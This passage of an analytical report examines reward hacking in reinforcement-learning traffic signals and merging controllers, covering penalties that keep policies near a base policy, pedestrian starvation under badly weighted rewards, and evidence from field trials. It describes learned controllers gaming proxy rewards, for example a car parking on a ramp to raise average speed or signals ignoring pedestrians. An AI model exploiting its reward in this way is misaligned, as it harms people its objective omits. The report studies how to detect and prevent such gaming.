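χ² = sum over all situations and actions of (learned share − base share)² ÷ base share.

Suppose a car on the ramp stands still 1% of the time under ordinary driving and 50% of the time under the learned policy. If we count only whether the car is standing or moving, √χ² is about 4.9. If ordinary drivers stood still only 0.01% of the time, √χ² would be about 50. The same behaviour incurs a larger penalty the rarer it is under the base policy.

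The simulator can't supply these shares directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the learned policy's situations from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate how much more common each situation has become under the learned policy.

They also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, the learned policy is at least as good as the base on the true reward whenever

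improvement in proxy reward ÷ σ ≥ √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A perfect correlation needs no penalty, and a weaker one allows less departure from the base. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits. It promises no improvement either, since in some problems no policy other than the base satisfies the condition.

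In the traffic task, the base policy was a network that imitated the human driving model. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
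| True reward (for comparison) | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the learned policy was about 25 times as bad as the base. With the best penalty, it beat the base and closed 84% of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions that the two policies would take in the same situation, closed 73%. Laidlaw and colleagues argue against the simpler version because a slightly different action can lead to a very different situation later. This might also be why detectors that compare actions had trouble with the parked car. The difference between the two penalties was modest in the traffic task but much larger in the researchers' simulation of insulin dosing, where the simpler penalty failed to improve on the base.

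The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal:

| Penalty strength λ | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At half the best penalty strength, the median hardly changed, but the huge spread means that at least one of the five runs still went badly wrong. At a quarter of the best strength, the penalty did almost nothing. Making the penalty too strong did far less harm than making it too weak, since a stronger penalty only kept the policy closer to ordinary driving.

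Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength λ by looking at the true reward, which the method is supposed to do without. This may be less of a problem for a road authority, because a simulator can report commute times after a run. The authority could use those times to choose λ even if they make a poor training reward. It could not do the same for goals that the simulator leaves out.

The unpenalised result does not show what typically happens, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings mainly to ensure that the network optimised the proxy properly and that hacking occurred without a penalty. Still, they began training from the base policy, so the network at first drove much like a person and then learned to stop merging.

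### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Two later groups have worked on the same benchmark problems. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, report that the proxy reward in the traffic task combines speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and that the true reward replaces speed with commute time. Average speed was therefore the faulty term in the proxy, and the other two terms did not prevent the car from parking.

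Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's penalised policies still reached some situations that the base policy rarely or never visits, where the guarantee does not hold. The second network had trained too little to recognise these situations, and training it for longer reduced the problem.

They also propose a more cautious objective. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting penalty is much like Laidlaw's, but has a different strength and a correction for the proxy reward the policy earns. To test this, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. Over a wide range of levels, their policies had higher average scores than Laidlaw's and varied less. This is evidence of robustness to a badly specified goal, but most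 of the sampled reward functions represent goals that no traffic engineer has had.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the reward rather than the policy. The method trains a controller on the current reward, shows an evaluator pairs of runs from this controller and a reference policy, and asks which run is better. It then learns a correction to add to the reward, mainly by lowering the value of behaviour that the original reward overrated. In the ramp example, an evaluator's preference for the run where the car merges would in effect be a signal to lower the reward for staying parked.

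On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues' work, the repaired rewards produced good policies with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The evaluator was a formula that applied the true reward with some random error. A person watching a few minutes of highway traffic might miss one stopped car on the ramp, especially if the rest of the traffic looked better than before.

Because both groups reuse existing benchmarks, their results provide little evidence of how often a speed reward would cause blocking on a different road. Some recent merging systems guard against blocking by measuring merges directly. *Z-Merge* (2025) reports the average highway speed, the ramp queue, and the share of ramp cars that merge without stopping or crashing. A blocked ramp could raise the average highway speed, but it would also lengthen the queue and lower the share of successful merges. In *Safe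 Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a car that avoids collisions gets 30% of its reward from a term for completing the merge.

### Why average speed did well in Manchester

Cars at a signal mostly either stand still or drive freely, so the delay they add each second is close to the number of standing cars. By the formula above, average speed also falls when the queue grows, so it makes sense that the Manchester rewards for queue length, delay and average speed led to similar waits. A highway merge is different because it slows many cars slightly and may not stop any. Average speed includes all those small losses, while a queue reward would count only a car standing on the ramp and so would favour letting it merge.

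The balance of traffic also differed. Highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' simulation, whereas the side roads in Manchester carried significant traffic. Suppose six cars are always moving freely on a main road. If a car arrives on the side street every 10 seconds and the signal there stays red, six cars are standing after a minute and the average speed has halved. With one arrival every 50 seconds, only one car is standing after a minute and the average has fallen by a seventh. Holding a side street at red therefore lowers the reward more slowly when the street is quiet.

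The Manchester controller's results suggest that it didn't ignore the side roads, at least not for long, although it was free to. With plain average speed as the reward, vehicles waited an average of 6.24 seconds in light traffic. By the same rough calculation as for the throughput reward, no more than 0.7% of vehicles, or about six in half an hour, could have been left without a green light. As with that reward, it is uncertain which vehicles the average includes, and some on the side roads may still have waited a long time.

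If a few of the ten training runs had produced controllers that starved a side road, keeping only the best run would have hidden them. Pan and colleagues were looking for such failures and reported them. The two studies are compatible because a speed reward can produce a good controller at a fairly balanced junction and still allow a bad one.

Like average waiting time, average speed is less sensitive to a queue when traffic is heavy. Five standing cars halve the average speed when five others are moving, but reduce it by only a tenth when 45 are. Multiplying by demand, as the most successful Manchester reward does, compensates by giving busy periods more weight. But if the multiplier were the number of cars present, the reward would be the sum of their speeds, and standing cars would not affect it. Twenty highway cars at 30 metres a second would score 600 whether one car or fifty stood on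 the ramp. If one ramp car joined them and the traffic slowed to 25 metres a second, the score would fall to 525.

### From the ramp to the signal

A signal can block a quiet road as effectively as a parked car can. A speed reward encourages this most when one road is much busier than the other and the controller either discounts the future heavily or counts only the first few cars on the quiet road. The closest equivalent to the blocked ramp is a ramp meter, a signal that controls the rate at which cars enter a highway. A meter rewarded only for the speed of all the cars it can detect could do well by staying red, although *sumoITScontrol* (2026) describes how meters can also have sensors for the queue on the ramp.

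The sudden change with network size is less likely to carry over to traffic signals in the same form. The car had to choose an exact acceleration at every step, and the small networks never learned to park. A signal that starves a side street only has to repeat "keep the current phase", which is one of the simplest possible policies, so using a small network is unlikely to give much protection. A larger network is not necessarily worse either. Genders and Razavi's deep network, which also received more information, did better than their small one.

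Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty could be adapted to a junction by using the existing actuated signal as the base policy. If that signal has a maximum green and always serves side-street cars within two minutes, it never produces a ten-minute red, so the penalty for one would be very large. But the controller's observations would have to include how long the red had lasted, or a ten-minute red would be indistinguishable from a short one. The penalty would also preserve the old signal's faults. If a broken detector had been leaving cyclists at red for years, the learned controller would incur no extra penalty for doing the same.

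## Road users and streets the reward leaves out

In most of the examples so far, a longer horizon or a more complete count would have ended the starvation, because the neglected driver's wait would then have lowered the reward. When the reward leaves people out entirely, their waits don't lower it over any horizon. Suppose a reward covers only vehicles, and a pedestrian phase stops all traffic for 12 seconds. Running that phase while cars are approaching lowers the reward, so the highest-scoring policy is to keep pedestrians waiting until the road is empty, which may take all day on a busy road.

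Leaving road users out of the reward does less harm if serving them takes no time from anyone else. For instance, pedestrians who share a green with parallel traffic can cross whenever that traffic moves. The omission does more harm when pedestrians need their own phase, because that phase takes time from other traffic.

### Pedestrians in Manchester

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tested 30 rewards on a version of the Manchester model with four pedestrian crossings. One phase gave all four crossings a green light and stopped all vehicles. The controller chose between this phase, the main road and the side roads, and could again extend any phase without limit. It received only one kind of information about pedestrians, which was whether anyone had pushed the button, recorded over the last 12 seconds. One person who had waited 12 seconds and a crowd that had waited ten minutes could therefore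 produce the same observation.

Each reward had the form

reward = a × vehicle reward + b × pedestrian reward, with a + b = 1.

The researchers gave both groups equal weight in every type of reward. For waiting time, delay and throughput, they also tried giving pedestrians 80% or 95% of the weight. They trained and tested the controllers as in the earlier Manchester comparison, with half-hour test runs.

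Average waiting time, in seconds:

| Reward or rule (pedestrians' weight) | Vehicles, low demand | Pedestrians, low demand | Vehicles, high demand | Pedestrians, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length (equal) | 7.9 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Average speed × demand (equal) | 8.2 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| Waiting time (equal) | 7.8 | 41.1 | 28.8 | 228.5 |
| Waiting time (95%) | 8.3 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 20.1 |
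| Delay (equal) | 6.4 | 849.5 | 14.4 | 849.5 |
| Delay (95%) | 7.9 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| Throughput (equal) | 18.7 | 23.6 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Throughput (95%) | 26.3 | 101.1 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Vehicle actuation | 10.6 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Longest queue first | 6.9 | 196.1 | 21.6 | 596.3 |

With equal weights, the delay reward gave vehicles some of the shortest waits in the study and left pedestrians waiting 14 minutes. Pedestrians who never got a green in a half-hour test would wait about 15 minutes on average, so this controller almost completely ignored them. Their wait was also the same at all three levels of vehicle demand, as expected if the pedestrian phase never ran. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton describe such controllers as "rarely, if ever, serving pedestrians". This is clearer evidence of starvation than any of the vehicle results at this junction.

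Giving pedestrians 95% of the weight cut their wait at low demand to 26 seconds and added 1.5 seconds to the average vehicle's wait. At 1,714 vehicles an hour, that adds up to about 44 minutes of vehicle time an hour. Each pedestrian saved nearly 14 minutes, so total waiting fell if more than three people an hour wanted to cross. At high demand, the break-even point was about twenty people an hour. The controller that ignored pedestrians would still have scored better in an evaluation that measured only vehicles.

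The change of weights is also a fairly direct test for reward gaming. The designers had included pedestrians in the reward but given them the wrong weight, and correcting it largely ended the starvation.

Equal weights may have failed because of how the rewards handle time. According to Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, the waiting-time penalty covers the seconds since the last decision. Suppose one pedestrian is waiting, one vehicle arrives every 2 seconds, and the changeover and shortest pedestrian green together take 12 seconds. Stopping the traffic for that long causes 0.5 × 12² ÷ 2 = 36 seconds of vehicle waiting, and the controller receives the whole penalty at once. Each extension of the vehicles' green adds 0.6 seconds to the pedestrian's wait. With a discount factor of 0.8 per decision, the penalties for extending it forever total only 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 seconds.

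With equal weights, serving the pedestrian is therefore twelve times as costly as never doing so. With 95% of the weight on pedestrians, serving costs 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 points and refusing costs 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the pedestrian gets a green. (This ignores the time that the stopped cars need to clear.)

A queue reward counts only the people and vehicles present when the controller decides. In the same example, it would count six stopped vehicles once, for a total of 6, and one waiting pedestrian at every decision, for a total of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Two waiting pedestrians would then be enough to get a green. This fits the finding that queue rewards served both groups without adjusted weights, but the explanation is an inference.

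Under the throughput reward, giving pedestrians a higher weight did not shorten their waits. At low demand, they waited 24 seconds when the weights were equal and 101 seconds when they had 95% of the weight. The reward gives points when people cross but deducts none while they wait, and a higher weight does not bring more people to the crossing. The 24-second wait is also evidence about what the earlier throughput controller was doing in Manchester. A controller that held the main road's green would have kept pedestrians waiting much longer, so the result fits needless phase changes better than starvation.

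The two rule-based signals also served pedestrians poorly. Longest-queue-first started the pedestrian phase only when the people waiting to cross outnumbered the vehicles standing at any one sensor. Vehicle actuation extended the green by 1.5 seconds whenever it detected a vehicle, so the pedestrian phase was hard to reach in heavy traffic.

Even the successful speed rewards had a possible loophole. One version added up the pedestrians' waiting times, divided the total by a desirable maximum, and capped the result at 1. Once the total reaches that maximum, longer waits and additional pedestrians no longer change the reward. The averages show no sign that the controllers exploited this cap. The printed formula also adds the waiting term instead of subtracting it, which would reward long waits, but this is probably a misprint, because the waits in the results were short.

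### Buses and the people inside them

Counting vehicles gives a bus the same weight as a car with one person in it. Suppose ten cars with one person each are waiting on one approach and a bus with 50 passengers is waiting on the other. The cars need 20 seconds to clear, the bus needs 4 seconds, and changing the signal between them loses 5 seconds.

| Who goes first | Extra wait for the others | Vehicle-seconds lost | Person-seconds lost |
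|---|---|---|---|
| The ten cars | Bus waits 25 seconds | 25 | 1,250 |
| The bus | Ten cars wait 9 seconds each | 90 | 90 |

If a bus and several cars carrying four people in total are waiting on conflicting approaches, a controller that counts vehicles sends the cars first, however many people are on the bus. A controller that counts people sends the bus first if it carries more than four.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that future work could weight vehicles by their expected number of passengers. This weighting would help a typical bus, but it would also make ten cars wait for an empty one. The reward of Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), described earlier, already counts people rather than vehicles.

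Vehicle counts also give a lorry the same weight as a small car. Koohy, Stein and colleagues point out in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that heavy goods vehicles emit far more than private cars when they accelerate. A controller that doesn't distinguish between them may stop a lorry to let one car through, even though stopping the car would cause less pollution.

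### Queues at the next junction

A controller's reward often covers only the approaches to its own junction. Suppose ten cars are waiting on the main road at junction A and three on its side street. The ten are heading for junction B, a few seconds' drive away, where their light will stay red for another 30 seconds, while the three have clear roads ahead.

If A serves the ten first, the three wait 25 seconds each, for a total of 75 vehicle-seconds. If A serves the three first, the ten wait 11 seconds each, for a total of 110. A reward that covers only A is therefore higher when the ten go first. But the ten would have to stop at B anyway, so waiting 11 seconds at A doesn't delay their trips. Serving them first costs the three a total of 75 vehicle-seconds and saves the ten no time. If the street to B is already full, the ten cars may also cause spillback. A pressure reward reduces this problem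 because it also counts vehicles on the road ahead.

Koohy and colleagues tested how local rewards perform in a network. They used a SUMO model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to real demand, and trained a separate deep Q-learning controller for each signal. They compared eleven rewards with their own implementation of MOVA, running each reward 20 times. Because normal traffic did not saturate the network, they repeated the experiment with 50% more vehicles.

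Average waiting time per vehicle, in seconds:

| Reward or rule | Normal traffic | 1.5 times normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Total waiting time | 33.6 | 185.5 |
| Longest wait × queue length | 40.9 | 117.6 |
| Longest wait | 45.4 | 182.4 |
| Longest wait, including neighbouring junctions | 50.5 | 337.1 |
| Queue length | 66.6 | 320.4 |
| MOVA | 163.0 | 219.6 |
| Pressure | 274.8 | 652.3 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 1,380.3 |

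Average speed had been among the best rewards at the single Manchester junction. In Ingolstadt it left drivers waiting 21 minutes on average in normal traffic, about eight times as long as MOVA. The queue reward did better than MOVA in normal traffic but worse in heavy traffic. The worst results may be too favourable because the averages leave out unfinished trips, as Koohy and colleagues acknowledge.

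They suspect that the speed controllers had trouble learning from the traffic they sent one another. While one controller learns, its changing signals alter the flow of cars to its neighbours, so a neighbour's earlier experience becomes misleading. Quiet junctions may be affected most, because their average speed depends on the few cars that an upstream signal releases. If this is right, the controllers failed to learn, and the result is not evidence of gaming. Each controller's focus on its own junction is also unlikely to explain the result alone, because MOVA sets each junction's signal separately too.

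The pressure result is hard to interpret because Koohy and colleagues describe pressure in the usual way, but their printed formula subtracts both upstream and downstream traffic from the reward, which would penalise vehicles on either side.

Adding a neighbouring junction's waits to the reward did not help. One reward combined the longest wait at the controller's own junction with a discounted longest wait at a neighbouring junction. Controllers trained on it did about as well in normal traffic as those trained without the neighbour's wait, given the variation between runs, but their average wait in heavy traffic was almost twice as long. This was possibly because much of the added penalty depended on decisions at the other junction, which made it harder for a controller to learn from its own decisions.

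Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization*, designed a method for cases where one junction increases its own reward while making traffic worse at another. In their example, a junction with little north–south traffic does this by giving east–west traffic an almost uninterrupted green, which causes severe problems at a neighbouring junction with heavy north–south traffic.

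One central controller could weigh both junctions, but the number of joint decisions doubles with every signal. Twenty signals that can each keep or change their phase have more than a million combinations. The method, called QCOMBO, avoids searching through them:

1. Each signal learns Q-values from its own observations and reward.
2. A central network learns a Q-value for the whole road network, using a weighted sum of all the local rewards.
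3. Training penalises any difference between the weighted sum of the local Q-values and the central one.

The third step makes the local estimates reflect effects on other junctions. Each signal still chooses its own action from its own Q-values. The researchers report that QCOMBO performed competitively in SUMO simulations with other recent methods for cooperating controllers. They also report that controllers trained on a small part of a network worked well on larger networks.

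The global reward also leaves people out, because it weights junctions by the road layout and not by the number of people at each one. The weights come from PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, which gives well-connected junctions more influence. The researchers reason that these junctions are at greater risk of congestion. If a central junction has a weight of 0.2 and one at the edge has 0.05, a point of local penalty in the centre counts as much as four at the edge.

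Zhang, Yang and Zha judged the controllers by their total reward and its components. They argue that if the reward is detailed enough, no one needs to inspect what the signals do. This evaluation cannot detect harm to anyone the reward leaves out.

### Measuring fairness

Even if a reward includes every group, its designer has to decide what fair treatment means. One option is to compare average waits. In Manchester at high demand, pedestrians waited 59 times as long as vehicles under the equal-weight delay reward. Under the throughput reward with 95% of the weight on pedestrians, vehicles waited an average of 74.1 seconds and pedestrians 74.5. But both groups waited about four times as long as under the queue reward.

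A controller rewarded only for equality could therefore score well by making everyone wait. Measuring the average wait of the worse-off group avoids this. That wait is 74.5 seconds under the throughput controller, 19.8 under the queue controller, and 17.9 under the one rewarded for average speed times demand.

Group averages can still hide one driver's long wait. Koohy and colleagues address this with a penalty that multiplies the longest wait by the queue length. Suppose nine cars have waited up to 20 seconds on the main road and one car has waited two minutes on the side street. The penalty is 120 × 10 = 1,200. If the signal serves the side-street car and nothing else changes, the penalty falls to 20 × 9 = 180. A penalty based on queue length alone would fall only from 10 to 9.

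This reward gave the shortest average wait in heavy traffic. Koohy and colleagues think this is because queue rewards almost always favour the busiest direction, so some drivers who cross that flow wait a long time. However, a few runs with this reward went much worse than the rest, which pulled its average of 118 seconds above the result in three-quarters of the runs.

The multiplication also ignores how long every driver except the longest-waiting one has waited. If one driver has been waiting for two minutes, another who has waited 119 seconds adds no more to the penalty than one who has just stopped. Counting people instead of vehicles does not fix this, but the growing penalty that Raeis and Leon-Garcia used does, because it covers each driver's wait separately.

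### Speeding on an empty road

The common rewards also leave out safety. Late at night, if no one else needs to cross, keeping the main road green scores best under any of them, because stopping a car can only add delay. But a driver who sees a row of green lights ahead may speed, and some speed rewards would even reward this. If the reward divides speed by the limit without a cap, a driver doing 39 mph on a 30 mph road scores 1.3, while one driving at the limit scores 1.

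Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, have taken the opposite approach, called "rest in red". The signals stay red until a vehicle approaches, and sensors give drivers at or below the speed limit a much earlier green, according to an August 2026 Associated Press story published as Fortune's *With 'virtual speed bumps,' these cities have reduced crashes* (2026) and Scripps News' *Green lights for good drivers*. These signals follow written rules and do not learn. Portland uses the method late at night and in the early morning, when traffic is light, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *"Rest in red" traffic safety technology*.

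Portland's first signal of this kind went live at Southeast Powell Boulevard and 28th Avenue in May 2024, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *PBOT Vision Zero June 2024 newsletter* (2024). A city official told the Associated Press that, in the city's own early results, the average speed at the first junction tested fell from 39 to 30 miles an hour, the speed limit. David Hurwitz, who leads an evaluation at Oregon State University, thinks it is too soon to draw broad conclusions and wants to check whether more drivers run red lights.

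Albuquerque's evidence is weaker. KRQE's *City says 'Rest on Red' technology is helping slow down drivers* (2023) reported the city's estimate that about half the drivers on Lead and Coal avenues had been speeding, many by 20 miles an hour. Six months after the signals changed, the figure was "less than half", which could be a large improvement or almost none. The city also credits the signals with a dramatic drop in crashes, but it had put three speed cameras nearby. The City of Albuquerque's *Automated speed enforcement is slowing down Albuquerque drivers* lists an average speed on Lead of 1.4 miles an hour below the limit among the cameras' results. The available figures cannot separate the effect of the signals from that of the cameras.

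North Carolina ran a broader test in which signals rested in red around the clock without checking drivers' speeds. A state spokesperson told the Associated Press that a 2023 study of five roads found 43% fewer crashes. Critics doubt that drivers will work out why they are stopping. One Albuquerque resident who likes the system notes that a single speeding driver can turn the light red for everyone nearby.

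A queue or delay reward would push a learning controller to abandon rest in red, because it penalizes each stop but not crashes or speeding. Adding a penalty for each speeding car would not be enough, since the controller could avoid it by keeping traffic stopped. The simulator would also have to include drivers who speed when they expect a green and change their habits over weeks. Because those habits change slowly, a reward horizon of a few minutes would miss most of the benefit of drivers slowing down.

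There is still little data from real streets for such a model. NITC, a transport research centre at Portland State University, notes that few signal strategies for reducing speed have been evaluated for effectiveness in the field. Its own study of several Oregon junctions runs until June 2029.

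## What deployed systems show

A simulator can record how long every driver and pedestrian waits, but a street trial provides only the data that its sensors record and its organisers publish. A few deployed systems have used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and only those could provide evidence of a learner gaming its reward on the street. Many more, including SCOOT and MOVA, optimise a formula that engineers wrote. Cities and companies describe others as "AI" without publishing the method, so their results may not come from learning.

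### Greater Manchester

The research behind the Manchester simulations was later used to manage real traffic, as Cabrejas Egea and colleagues mention. They worked with Vivacity Labs (now VivaCity), a British company that makes camera-based traffic sensors. According to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*, the system began controlling its first junction, on Manchester's Inner Ring Road at the border with Salford, in January 2020. Two neighbouring junctions followed in mid-2020.

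In the next stage, a single learned controller ran five junctions at once, according to a 2021 Vivacity conference paper excerpted in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. At another stage, Vivacity left a controller in charge of the junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. with nobody monitoring it, relying on automatic alerts to report problems. Vivacity compared the controller with the existing system in an A/B test, alternating between the two.

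The trial summaries do not specify the reward. Vivacity described its planned product as focused on reducing congestion. The simulations had favoured a reward of average speed multiplied by demand, but the company does not confirm that it used this reward on the street.

It has published three headline figures, which measure different things:

| Reduction | What fell | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Average vehicle waiting time, compared with vehicle actuation | A simulated region of six junctions |
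| 30% | Average journey time on "key routes" | On the street, early results |
| 23% | Average journey time across one junction | On the street |

Vivacity does not list the key routes. If they were the main-road movements, drivers on a side street could each have waited two minutes longer without changing the 30% figure.

The third figure has the most detail behind it. VivaCity (2022) reports an average of 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys under the existing system and 43 seconds over 57,660 journeys under its own. (The rounded times give 22%, not 23%.) With so many journeys, chance is unlikely to explain a 12-second difference. However, the existing system handled almost twice as many journeys, and the summary doesn't break them down by approach, time of day or type of road user. If the learned controller ran during more of the quiet hours, lighter traffic could explain part of its lead.

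The comparison also depends on how well the existing system was calibrated. In the 2021 paper, Vivacity claims that SCOOT's performance often gets worse by up to 30% over time because recalibrating it is expensive. A well-calibrated junction that took 43 seconds to cross would take 55 seconds if it became 28% slower. If the existing signal had deteriorated as much as Vivacity describes, recalibrating it might have achieved the whole saving. The summary does not include the date of its last calibration.

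The 23% also comes from a single junction. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public programme in a region that later tried the same system, the Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years and ended with this result at a junction in Salford in 2021. An average over all 15 would be more informative, since even a system with no real effect would do well at a few of them by chance.

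The published results don't include pedestrian waiting times, although the system had information about pedestrians. According to the trade article *Smart Junctions 5G*, a later deployment on the A6 in Salford used 57 sensors at nine junctions, with detection zones for pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. In *Smart junctions*, Watts, an engineer at Transport for Greater Manchester, gives his early impression that the controller's decisions were sensible and realistic. He says it served the phases with the most vehicle demand, and pedestrians "when appropriate".

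This is evidence against the worst kind of starvation, because an engineer observing the signal would probably notice if the pedestrian phase never ran. But it doesn't show whether pedestrians waited 30 seconds or three minutes. Watts wrote that the full evaluation would consider pedestrians, cyclists, buses and cars, but the company's later headline figure was still a journey time.

### Cambridge

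A trial in Cambridge compared the learned controller with a stronger baseline, a recently recalibrated version of MOVA. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that motor traffic had similar journey times under both systems. The Cambridge and Salford junctions may differ in many ways, but this result fits the suspicion that part of the gain in Salford came from using an out-of-date baseline.

The organisers had planned to measure more than motor traffic. Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021) lists the number of pedestrians and their average wait, cyclists' average wait and green time, and bus journey times. These measures are close to what a test for starvation would need, although an average can hide a few long waits. The plan also called for a final performance report in June 2022.

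The summaries that followed do not include those waits. Connecting Cambridgeshire credits the system with "significant benefits for active travel" (walking and cycling) but gives no figures. Mark Nicholson, VivaCity's chief executive, said the trial had proved that AI can detect pedestrians and cyclists more effectively than traditional techniques, which makes it possible to give them priority, but better detection does not by itself shorten their waits.

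An outside evaluator compared the algorithm with MOVA. The key findings VivaCity chose to list cover only the sensors, not waiting times. The sensors were as accurate as wire loops by day and night and supplied richer data about road users' behaviour.

On 7 July 2021, VivaCity began running the signals at Hills Road and Cherry Hinton Road with a rule called Max Occupancy, which was simpler than the learned controller that later replaced it. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues use almost the same name, Maximum Occupancy, for the longest-queue-first rule, which kept pedestrians waiting for minutes in the later simulation with crossings. The street version may have treated pedestrians differently, for instance by running their phase whenever someone pressed the button. The planned measurements could have shown whether it did.

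VivaCity has since changed its product. Its *Smart Junctions Early Adopter Programme* calls the system tested in Manchester and Cambridge the "predecessor" of Smart Signal Control. The British government's purchasing site describes *Smart Signal Control* as a way to connect AI sensors to urban traffic control systems. VivaCity may therefore have moved from replacing the control algorithm to supplying existing ones with better data, although the description does not rule out that the new product also uses learning.

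### Lemgo

The trial in Lemgo, a town in north-western Germany, is easier to assess because its reward is public. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, an applied research institute, put a controller trained in SUMO in charge of one junction. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, gives the reward as

reward = −(α₁ × vehicles' travel time + α₂ × pedestrians' travel time),

where α₁ and α₂ are weights. He does not give their values, which is a significant gap, because such weights could decide whether pedestrians got a green light in the Manchester simulations.

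Müller's team compared the learned controller with the conventional one nine times. Each comparison used periods of one to several hours with very similar amounts of traffic, either medium or heavy. Travel time, measured with cameras at the junction, was about 10% lower on average with the learned controller.

Cameras miss cars queuing beyond their field of view, so a controller could appear to reduce travel time while leaving a longer queue out of sight. Müller's team checked for this with Google's floating car data, which come from moving vehicles and covered 300 metres of road in each direction. Travel times had fallen there too, although Müller doesn't report by how much. The check makes it less likely that the controller benefited from a capped queue count, which can reward a controller for starving an approach of green time.

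Pedestrians' travel time is part of the reward, but the field results cover only vehicles. The camera software recognised only cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers, so it could not have timed pedestrians without further development.

*KI4LSA* (2023), the project's white paper from Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, describes the project's focus as shorter waits and queues for private motor traffic. This is compatible with the reward if α₂ was small. Five other towns had told the institute that their goals for traffic signals included walking, cycling, public transport and carbon neutrality, as well as "green waves" for cars. The white paper acknowledges that the system does not cover all of these goals, but says it could conceivably be extended to walking and cycling.

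Some observations in Lemgo suggest that drivers may have been better off in light traffic. Project members noticed shorter phases than before and found them more pleasant, because drivers no longer waited for what seemed a needlessly long time. This was their subjective judgement, and the nine measured comparisons did not include light traffic.

According to the white paper, the controller would also clearly favor the busiest directions if a town installed it on a bypass route. Results from such a site would need a separate figure for the quiet crossing road.

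Müller describes a problem close to reward gaming. Some of the controller's switching was optimal for the criterion it had learned, such as low travel time, but undesirable in terms of traffic psychology, meaning how people at the junction experience the signal. He considers such effects impossible or nearly impossible to express in a reward, so the team prevented the controller from choosing certain phase changes.

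Müller does not describe the individual phase changes or say whether they ever occurred on the street. The case is evidence that designers of a field trial had to deal with a gap in their reward, but it does not confirm that a deployed signal exploited one.

The Lemgo project's organisers had planned to include ten sets of signals along a street, but equipping the junctions took so much work that they managed only one, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022). The 15–20% reduction in noise and pollutants reported alongside the travel-time result comes from simulation.

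### Signals that optimise a written formula

Almost all the adaptive signals on real streets follow rules that engineers wrote. Watts notes that Greater Manchester alone has about 1,000 SCOOT sites and 250 MOVA sites. He considers it a weakness that neither system's algorithms can account for pedestrians and cyclists.

In *Embracing machine learning to keep us all moving* (Industrial Strategy blog, 2019), Vivacity makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that existing algorithms adapt to "detections of lumps of metal". The company was promoting a rival product, but Watts works for the authority that runs the signals. He says the situation lasted because engineers doubted that counts of pedestrians and cyclists were accurate enough to use, and because political priorities helped maintain what he calls a "vehicle-first approach".

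These systems can prioritise public transport. SCOOT, for example, can give late buses a green light. Vivacity calls this a blunt instrument because it overrides the optimisation for everyone else and makes the whole system perform worse.

TfL, London's transport authority, has tested signals that give priority to pedestrians by default instead of vehicles. In May 2021 it changed 18 crossings so that pedestrians had a green light until a sensor detected an approaching vehicle. The signal then turned red for pedestrians, let the vehicle through, and returned to green. TfL's data suggest that journeys on foot became quicker and more people obeyed the red light, with virtually no effect on traffic.

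If so, the earlier arrangement at these crossings made pedestrians wait for almost no benefit to drivers. This resembles reward gaming but is not an example of it, because people chose the old behaviour and no controller learned it. The result may also depend on location, since on a busy road approaching vehicles would keep pedestrians at red almost all the time.

In June 2024, TfL announced that it had moved London's main signal system from its old control system to a new one called Real Time Optimiser (TfL, 2024). TfL, which manages about 6,400 signal sites, says London is "moving towards" a system that optimises green time for all street users, including pedestrians and cyclists. The announcement is evidence that TfL intends to widen the objective, not a measured result for pedestrians.

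### Products described as AI

News reports about "AI" traffic lights have become common but seldom explain how the signals set their timings. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, covered a large programme in August 2026. Inc. Russia, citing the regional authority, reported on a programme in the Tees Valley in north-east England. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) and The Standard's *Hong Kong to roll out smart traffic lights* (2026) describe two more.

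| Place | Basis for the timings | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
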